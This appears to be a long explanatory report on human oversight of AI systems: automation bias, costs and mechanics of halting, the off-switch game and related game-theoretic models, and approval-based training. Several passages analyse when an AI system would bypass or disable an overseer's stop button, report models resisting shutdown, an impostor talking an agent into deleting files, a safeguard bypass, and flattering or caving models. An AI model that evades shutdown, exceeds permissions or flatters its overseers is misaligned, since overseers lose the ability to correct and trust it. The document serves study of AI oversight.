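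Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms (breast X-rays) to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The experts were quite capable of judging these images, but they still went along with many of the errors.

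General training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a small trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

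These participants could, in principle, have done the work themselves. In a study presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested people in a position closer to the supervisor's. They gave them three to ten minutes to decide whether a language model had answered questions about a long text correctly or written a working program. The researchers then trained the model further with human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people rate highly. The model became no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that the checkers accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs.

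The difference in ability between person and machine seems to matter a great deal. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more capable, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. That is discouraging for an overseer whose system outperforms her, although most of these experiments concerned decisions people made with an AI's advice, and few resembled a control room.

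These experiments, like test cases for an AI system, need problems with known answers, so researchers make checking harder by limiting time or recruiting less skilled people. Participants also decide whether to accept an answer, which is easier than deciding whether to halt a system. Rejecting a diagnosis in an experiment doesn't delay any patient's treatment. The supervisor who stops the network will have to justify her decision the next morning, so she may disagree with the system more often than she stops it.

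### Why overseers don't stop

An overseer may leave a harmful system running because she sees no sign of trouble, because she sees one but doesn't believe it, or because she believes it but would lose too much by acting on it. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart. Some of the riders at Davis station don't fit any of them. They saw the danger and had nothing to lose by pressing the stop button, but they may not have known it was there.

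Training can easily teach overseers where a stop button is and what it does, but it helps less when there is no sign of a problem or when they have stopped looking. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues reported that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid did not flag. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error. On this evidence, the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act calls for would help overseers question a bad recommendation more than notice a silent failure.

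Changing the work is probably a better remedy for lapses of attention. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines prioritize automated alerts for unstable approaches and landings, which they think might be the most effective single way to improve go-around decisions. Langer and colleagues mention time limits on oversight tasks as something auditors could check. At many airports, software inserts images of fictional weapons among the real scans so that targets don't become too rare for security staff and managers can see who misses them. An electricity company could similarly plant simulated faults on the supervisor's screen. None of these measures would help with a failure that produces no sign, like the bad transformer advice, and neither would giving the supervisor more authority or promising not to blame her.

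Training helps more when an overseer sees a warning sign but doesn't believe it. In June 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about their agents and decided that the evaluation could continue. They may have needed a better idea of what such alerts can lead to. In the earlier worked example, most of the supervisor's alarms are false, so the supervisor needs to know that an 11% chance of harm is still more than five times the chance at which halting becomes worthwhile.

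This works only if the trigger is a reliable sign of danger. Telling pilots to follow criteria that are stricter than the risk justifies may teach them to distrust the rest of the manual. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend updating the definition of a stable approach as well as making pilots more aware of the danger.

Authority helps an overseer who believes the sign but would otherwise need somebody's permission to act on it. Perez describes a change California made after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Federal law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Other employees who see a hazard can only refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. California's refinery rule authorizes every employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit to order one. For the supervisor, the equivalent would be authority to return to the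 fixed schedule without waking a manager.

Formal authority to stop a system does not by itself ensure that overseers will use it, as the pilots' record shows. Gaube and colleagues list motivation among the human factors in oversight, and available time and clear responsibilities among the organisational ones. An overseer who must meet a target for uninterrupted operation may have the right to stop the system but a strong reason not to.

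Protection from blame changes that reason directly. Suppose the supervisor is reprimanded whenever she stops the network, because nobody can see the blackout she may have prevented, and the blame for letting a blackout happen is five times as bad for her as the reprimand. She then does better to stop the network only when the chance of a blackout is above 20%. The imperfect sign in the worked example raises that chance to only about 11%, so she ignores the sign, and a stop that would have been worth +0.50 per operation is worth nothing.

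She would act on that sign if the blame for a blackout were more than about nine times as bad as the reprimand. At about fifty times, her threshold would match the 2% that is best for everyone combined. The company can move towards that ratio by making the reprimand milder, but removing every consequence would go too far, because she would then have reason to halt at the slightest doubt, and halting every operation has a value of −0.99. Skitka and colleagues also found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

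As a compromise, Blajev and Curtis propose that airlines set targets for go-around compliance and investigate every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Pilots who land anyway would have to account for the decision but would have little reason to hide what happened.

The company also has to decide whether to hold the supervisor responsible when she lets the system run and a town loses power. She could say that the system normally knows better than she does, and the company would find that excuse hard to reject because it would usually be true. But if the company fully excuses her on that ground, she risks nothing by waiting and has no personal reason to stop the system.

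## What a halt costs and whether it takes effect

An overseer who fears blame for waiting may stop the system at every doubt. That is sensible only if a halt loses little, is safe and stops the system completely. In the worked example, a halt lost C = 1, so a 2% chance of harm was enough to justify one, and acting on the imperfect sign was worth +0.50 per operation. If C were 5, a halt would require about a 6% chance of harm, and the sign would be worth +0.27. If C were 10, the threshold would be about 11%, which is roughly the chance of harm when the sign appears, so the sign would be worth nothing.

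### Safe states

The AI Act's term "safe state" is less exact than the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. A robot holding a pane of glass by suction may drop it if the power is cut, whereas a controlled stop lets the robot put the glass down.

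Suppose the network system is halfway through moving a district from one line to another. An immediate cut might leave the district connected to neither. A controlled stop would let the system finish the move and hand over to the fixed schedule, but if the supervisor pressed the button because she distrusts its switching, she may not want it to switch anything else. A separate, simpler controller could complete the move instead, but the company would have to build it beforehand.

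A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. A locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away in about an hour. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

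Perez, who recounts the accident, distinguishes four types of stop. An escalator is the simplest, because the danger is visible and stopping rarely makes it worse. An immediate halt can still throw riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" of up to 60 inches when there was no emergency. The second type is the process plant, where operators have to shut things down in a set order.

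The railway is the third type. A stopped train endangers the train behind it, so in 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosives to the rail as a warning. Stopping for a passenger alarm can also be dangerous. On current trains, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform if stopping in a tunnel would be worse.

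The fourth type, AI agents that work through many online services, can combine all these difficulties. An agent may have already scheduled tasks and sent instructions that other software will carry out after it stops, and several companies may each control only part of the agent. Unlike an escalator or a train, it may also work against the halt.

### Three Mile Island

Whether a halt is the cautious choice depends on what it stops. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

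Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. But the operators were watching the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. They had learned never to let it fill completely, and it was filling. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, they couldn't tell whether water still covered the reactor core. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core overheated.

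The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. But it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and examined what had confused the operators. The tank's level gauge was probably accurate, but the operators had learned to use it to judge how much water was in the reactor, and during the accident the tank could fill while the reactor was losing water.

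The supervisor could make the same mistake at two in the morning. Taking line 4 out of service may be a protective action, like the emergency pumps, and her button returns the network to a schedule that would put the line back in service. If the forecast was right, pressing the button would cause the overload. She would be better off with a second button that leaves every line as it is and blocks further commands.

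After the accident, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as pressure and temperature without first diagnosing the fault. The electricity company could similarly forbid anyone to reconnect a line the system has disconnected until the line's measured temperature is below a set limit. The supervisor could follow that rule without knowing why the system disconnected the line.

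### Where someone can halt an AI system

An AI model only produces output. If someone asks it to send an e-mail, it writes a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the message. Perez points out that overseers can therefore halt this program, whatever the model produces.

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which an AI system can be halted, from the hardware up to the software through which it acts. Someone other than the system's developer or owner may control a given level. Each level allows both narrow and broad stops, which differ greatly in how much disruption they cause. For four levels, the table gives typical examples of what a stop leaves running.

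| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer or hosting company | Block one customer | Withdraw the model | Copies held elsewhere, tasks already handed to other software |
| Tools and credentials | Deployer or the service that issued the access | Revoke one password | Revoke all access | The model itself, and any account that nobody revoked |
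| Network | Deployer's technicians or a network operator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Work on local machines, commands already delivered |
| Data centre | Owner of the building or the chips | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building | Copies in other data centres, actions already taken |

The supervisor's button probably revokes the system's permission to send commands to the switches. Revoking it is fast and doesn't require the developer's help, but a command already queued for five past two may still run unless the button also clears the queue. When Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion, it could protect its own servers but not switch off agents running at another company.

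Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a halt should establish where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to check that it worked. Nobody has time to find the answers at two in the morning, so the company would need to prepare a list of contacts and mechanisms for likely incidents.

A halt that leaves part of the system running affects the value formula in the same way as a late halt, because both prevent only part of the loss. If the cost of a halt, C, is 1, the halt must prevent at least 17.5% of the loss for the imperfect sign to be worth acting on. If C is 5, it must prevent about 55%.

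Checking whether a halt worked takes less expertise than judging the system's outputs. The supervisor can look for new commands in the log, though an empty log at one level doesn't rule out activity at another. People who raise an alarm also need to know that someone has received it. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so. They noticed little or no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

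Making a halt easy to order risks letting an impostor order one. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users. This was a broad halt that applied to whole models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against misuse in cyberattacks and other dangerous work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security.

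On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

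The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. The ban on access by foreign nationals covered those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the company couldn't check nationality in real time, all users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

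The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

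But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government published no specific finding to compare with them. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accused the company of releasing Fable 5 despite knowing that a bypass was possible, and another source described it as dismissive of Amazon's report. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

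If Anthropic's tests are right, the halt prevented very little, because an attacker could get the same help from models that were still online. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They argued that the order had hurt the people who protect networks by taking the best models away from them.

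The halt could have been much more disruptive, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most of its users could go back to whatever they had used the week before. An official who couldn't yet assess Amazon's report but feared attacks on banks or power grids might reasonably have accepted that disruption for a few days. A halt of almost three weeks is harder to justify on the same evidence, because by then experts had had time to examine it.

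The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this first stage relied on limiting who could use it.

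For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to measures that included looking for security risks and reporting malicious activity. The government kept the power to reimpose the controls.

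### Dependence

A halt does more harm as people lose the ability to work without the system. The electricity company's fixed schedule may suit the network when engineers write it, but five years later thousands of customers have electric cars and solar panels, and the engineers who used to run the network by hand have retired. If C has risen from 1 to 10, the supervisor's sign is useless, even though it detects harmful operations as well as before.

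Skills may start to fade much sooner. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods a few months apart, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

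As people who no longer do the work lose skill, they get worse at noticing when the system does it badly and at taking over from it. A halt may therefore be most disruptive when the overseer is least able to tell whether it is necessary.

Halting a system doesn't restore what it has already damaged. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After the agent was switched off, the plants would still be down and would take days to recover. Israel already depends on desalination in this way, and in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its capacity.

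The harm from a halt also depends on how many systems stop at once. Fable 5's users could turn to other models, but an order against every comparable model would have removed that option. The US government imposed a similarly broad halt in 2010, when it suspended deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

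### Making a halt cheaper

Making the system's actions reversible can reduce the loss. If an agent's e-mails wait ten minutes before they go out and its deleted files stay recoverable for a month, an overseer can cancel recent work after noticing a problem. Late signs of a problem are then more useful, and false alarms are less harmful. But some work can't wait. A power line about to overload, for example, may need switching within seconds.

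Partial stops also help. When one of Fable 5's filters blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the user usually loses little from a false alarm. Because C is so small, it makes sense for Anthropic to set the filters to halt at the slightest doubt, even though they then block many requests that are probably harmless.

In 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their automated steering, but the remedy was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The electricity company could similarly let the supervisor remove one district from the system's control or limit the system to giving advice. A partial stop leaves the rest of the risk in place, so she would still need to be able to stop the whole system when she can't locate a failure.

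A fallback stays useful only if people maintain it. Suppose the company updates the fixed schedule every year and runs the network on it one night a month. Even if every operation that night lost as much as a false alarm, the average loss over the month would be about 0.07 per operation. If the drills kept C at 1 instead of 10, they would preserve a sign worth +0.50. They would also show whether the button works. But managers may be tempted to cancel the drills, because they cause a visible loss every month to prepare for an emergency that may never come.

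### Deciding to restart

Restarting a system usually takes more knowledge than stopping it. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It allowed the aircraft to return 20 months later, after a software change, new pilot training and a fresh review of the design.

In the worked example, the supervisor needed a sign only twice as likely in a harmful operation as in a harmless one to justify a halt. Once the imperfect sign has appeared, the chance of harm is about 11%, and at the same stakes a restart makes sense only if that chance falls below 2%. Lowering it that far requires a check that a harmless operation is more than six times as likely to pass as a harmful one.

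But if staying on the fixed schedule costs 10 per operation, 11% is just low enough to restart without any check. Dependence on a system therefore makes people slower to halt it and quicker to restart it. These numbers could justify a company's restart even if it was wrong to let its fallback decay so far.

Restarting doesn't always require someone to understand the system's outputs. After Boeing 787 batteries failed in January 2013, the regulator let the aircraft fly again once airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method, before the accident investigation had finished. Anthropic could test whether its new filter blocked one known technique. In both cases, people knew which fault to fix, but a supervisor who cannot judge an AI system's outputs may not know this.

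The engineers could recalculate the decision about line 4 by the afternoon, so the supervisor can leave the restart to them. If the system's work is beyond the engineers too, the company has to rely on indirect evidence, such as test cases or a trial. For a trial, it could return control of one district to the system first, much as Mythos 5 went first to a limited group. The trial would probably reveal a common fault, but both it and the test cases could easily miss a rare one.

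## How a better-informed system behaves when others can switch it off

So far, the network system has switched lines the same way whether or not the supervisor has a button. A more capable system might take the button into account. Computer scientists have used game theory to work out when such a system would have a reason to leave the button alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

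A perfectly rational human lets the robot go ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. If the robot decides alone, it can get at most max(E[U], 0), the larger of U's average and zero. Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, for the same reason that free information can't hurt someone who decides well. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

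Suppose the utility U of an action is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e. This falls below 1.0 once e passes about 0.39. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a robot that is 99% sure its action is good.

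| Human's error rate | Waiting, robot 70% sure | Waiting, robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 3.96 |
| 1% | 2.75 | 3.92 |
| 10% | 2.34 | 3.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| *Acting at once* | *1.00* | *3.90* |

The more confident robot stops waiting for the human's decision once the human is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. A system that outperforms its overseer will often be this confident, and sometimes that confidence will be justified.

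In the first example, waiting gains 1.8 − 4.6e compared with acting at once. This is the value V of stop authority from the earlier worked example, with p = 0.3, B = 4, L = 6 and no loss from the halt itself. So a system that maximises what the supervisor values will leave her stop button alone when it estimates that V is positive. If she stops it on hunches, V is negative and the system has a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

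They also derive a formula for humans who make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting gains

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When her choices have nothing to do with U, the first term is zero, and her pressing the switch gives the robot no information about U.

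If designers respond by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, it does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. For example, a network system that asked about every line would leave the supervisor with thousands of questions she can't answer.

Even an unsure system may have a better source of information than its overseer. Suppose the robot in the first example could use a temperature sensor to check whether its action is good, and that the sensor is wrong 5% of the time while the human is wrong 20% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 1.88, while disabling the switch, reading the sensor and then deciding is worth 2.57. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how uncertain the system is and what other information it can get.

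### When the human sees less than the system

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. Its main example is about deleting files. A user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy, written for version 1.0, or modern, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The user and the assistant receive the same payoff if the code runs, and zero if it doesn't.

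| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when it has modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases now yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4, and no other policy does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, even though their interests are identical.

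Garber and colleagues also show, in Proposition 4.3, that if the human's observations add nothing to the system's, there is an optimal policy in which the system never waits. The system already has all the information that could make her choice useful, so asking her can't improve the result. If instead the system's observations add nothing to hers, there is an optimal policy in which it always waits.

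If the supervisor knows only what is on her screen, and the screen only summarizes readings the network system already uses, the system has nothing to gain by waiting for her. It would have something to gain if she knew something it didn't, such as what a customer had told her by phone or that a hospital's backup generator was out of service. Her preferences are also useful information, because she may be unable to judge a switching decision but still know better than the system which of two possible blackouts would be worse.

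In a second version of the game, giving the human more information can make the system defer less. The operating system is now 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is type A or type B.

| User's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. She refuses on either version that starts with 1 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant should run type A code at once and ask only about type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, which avoids the payoff of −5, and the average rises to 4/3. If the assistant always waited instead, the average would be 7/6.

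A user can learn from the fact that the assistant asks her a question. If it asks only about type B code, she can infer that the code is type B. This doesn't help her if she can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1, because type B code is terrible on one and good on the other. Once she can tell them apart, it becomes worthwhile for the assistant to ask less often so that she can infer more from each question.

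More information never lowers the best achievable payoff in this model, so less deference isn't necessarily bad for the user. But this depends on her working out what each question implies. If she doesn't, more information can leave both players worse off, and the assistant might do better by giving her less information. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

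In the file deletion game, the assistant could also tell the user which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Sharing information this way wouldn't help the supervisor much. The user in the model is perfectly rational, so she understands everything she is told, but the supervisor could receive all of the several thousand readings about line 4 and still not know whether it was about to overload.

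### A system with different goals

Both games assume that the system and the human share the same payoff, which is the main objection to applying them here. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has the right goal and is unsure only of the details. When a system in either game bypasses the human, it does so because that is better for her on average. Legislators require a way to stop AI systems partly because nobody can be sure that a real system would bypass people for that reason.

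Garber and colleagues partly accept the objection. They point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so a system that avoids shutdown to maximise it may still do something its users wouldn't want.

Even a system with nearly the right goal can go wrong if its beliefs are wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a system can ignore the human's corrections if its designers make a mistake in programming its reward or its initial beliefs about that reward. The human is most useful when the system is overconfident, but the system then has the least reason to consult her. Suppose the robot in the first example is 99% sure its action is good, when the true chance is 70%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot estimates that acting at once is worth 3.90 and waiting is worth 3.56, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is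 worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 2.34.

Some results don't depend on shared goals. The value formula describes what the supervisor's halts are worth to people whatever the system is trying to achieve, as long as the halts work and the system doesn't change its behaviour to avoid them. The file deletion game still shows that a system may have reasons to bypass its overseer even when their interests coincide. But without shared goals, we lose the reassuring result that uncertainty about human preferences gives the system a reason to wait.

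Consider a system that receives a payoff of 1 for finishing its task and 0 if someone halts it, whatever the effect on people. Its expected payoff depends on how often the supervisor halts it, not on whether her halts are accurate. With the imperfect sign from the worked example, she halts 5.55% of operations, so submitting to her has an expected payoff of about 0.94. If the system can disable her button but gets nothing if caught, it will leave the button alone only if the chance of being caught is above 5.55%. A more cautious supervisor halts more often, which gives the system more reason to bypass her.

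If the system disabled the button, it would exceed its permissions, and a log may record that. Better still, the company can put the stop out of the system's reach, in the program that passes the system's commands to the switches.

Another approach is to make deference part of the system's objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the usual requirements: people should be able to turn the system off safely, and the system should neither block nor trigger the shutdown mechanism and should otherwise do its job well. The ban on triggering shutdown is included because some early designs, meant to make a system indifferent to shutdown, could leave it just as willing to switch itself off.

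In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system learns from its rewards when to act alone and when to ask, so it doesn't have to be unsure what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of built-in objectives guarantees deference in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such a proof applies to a system that has those objectives, but showing that a trained model has them is much harder. *The Veto Variable* cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable disposition. It is not known whether that disposition would persist in situations unlike those in training. Experimenters have reported that some language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, at rates that vary greatly between models.

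### Officials whom voters can dismiss

A system can also leave the off switch alone and avoid whatever would make its overseer use it. Political scientists and economists have studied a similar problem with elected officials, who usually know more about their work than the voters who can dismiss them.

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986), an elected official first learns how favourable conditions are and then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, and re-elect her if it reaches a cutoff. If effort and conditions both range from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, she has to make a full effort when conditions are at 0.5. When conditions are at 0.8, she makes an effort of 0.625 and the result is again 0.5, so voters gain nothing from the better conditions. When conditions are below 0.5, she can't reach the cutoff,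 so she makes no effort.

This assumes the office is valuable enough to be worth a full effort. Later economists showed that voters would do better to relax the cutoff over time, although Ferejohn had thought they should keep it constant. An official facing any given cutoff still does just enough to pass.

An electricity company that replaced its system after any month with more than 20 power cuts might get similar results. In a calm month, the system would have no reason to aim for fewer than 20. In a stormy month, it would have no reason to prevent further cuts once it could no longer stay within the limit.

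Voters in Ferejohn's model lose all control over the official if they each care only about their own share of what the official provides. The official needs only a bare majority, so she can play voters off against each other until they demand nothing. Voters regain control if they judge the official by the total amount provided. Likewise, the company would do better to count power cuts across the whole network than to ask each district manager whether he was satisfied.

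Ferejohn's official works less hard than voters would like. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) examines officials who knowingly choose the wrong action because it is popular. Voters think that one of two actions is more likely to be right, and the official knows which one is. Voters don't know whether she shares their preferences. If she values staying in office more than choosing the action she prefers, and voters won't learn the outcome before the election, she always chooses the popular action, even when she shares their preferences and knows that it is bad for them.

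If the popular action is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the voters' preferences, an official whom nobody could dismiss would make the right choice 80% of the time. An official who wants to be re-elected takes the popular action even when she knows it is wrong, because voters would punish her for opposing it. She is therefore right only 60% of the time, which is no better than letting the voters decide.

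Feedback can change this. Suppose the official values staying in office twice as much as choosing the action she prefers, and let q be the chance that voters learn before the election whether her choice was right. Always choosing the popular action can be her best strategy only if q is below 25%. If q is above 50%, she may do best by always choosing the right action, even when she prefers the wrong one. Between 25% and 50%, officials who share the voters' preferences choose the right action, and some of the others do so to keep their jobs.

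Maskin and Tirole also consider officials who must spend resources to find out which action is right. An official who faces re-election is less willing to do this than one who doesn't, but she has a reason to pay for opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions may be better left to officials whom voters can't dismiss.

This could be an argument against giving an uninformed overseer a stop button. If the supervisor tends to halt the system whenever it takes a major line out of service, she may teach it to leave overloaded lines running. But the argument depends on the official probably sharing the voters' preferences. If only half of officials did, one whom nobody could dismiss would choose correctly half the time, and following popular opinion would be better. People may have little basis for estimating how likely an AI system is to share their preferences.

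Maskin and Tirole, in *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, find that officials who spend money on interest groups to win votes increase the public deficit when voters can't see how the spending affects it. If voters can see the effect but don't know how inclined officials are to spend, elections may make officials more careful. An AI system could do similar hidden damage by overheating the transformers to avoid power cuts, and customers would be satisfied for years.

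### Training on human approval

An AI system doesn't need to care about staying in service to behave like these officials. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can reward only the qualities they notice. In the experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, such training led people to accept more wrong answers. A 2024 mathematical analysis by Leon Lang and others, cited by Garber and colleagues, similarly concluded that training can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws when the people giving feedback see only part of it.

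OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it before the release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

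Other recent studies change a quality that people like or respond to and then measure accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth reduced reliability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since another form of training in the same study raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points without measurably changing persuasiveness. These studies are indirect evidence about an overseer with a stop button, because the developers in them aimed for warmth or persuasion rather than approval itself.

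People may also approve more of a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Participants rated the models arguing for the theories as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. The researchers had told the models that they could lie, so training on approval didn't cause the lies, but training on those ratings would have rewarded misleading people. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, which suggests that feedback still helps when it comes from somebody who knows the truth.

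*Challenging the Evaluator*, a 2025 study of how language models respond when users disagree with them, found that an overseer cannot reliably learn more by challenging the system. When users simply asserted that an answer was wrong, the models gave in 84.5% of the time, whether or not the user was right. They kept correct answers somewhat more often than incorrect ones, so their reaction carries some information. The study recommends presenting both answers in a new session and asking the model to evaluate them. If the supervisor told the network system that line 4 was fine and it put the line back, she would have learned little about whether the line was fine.

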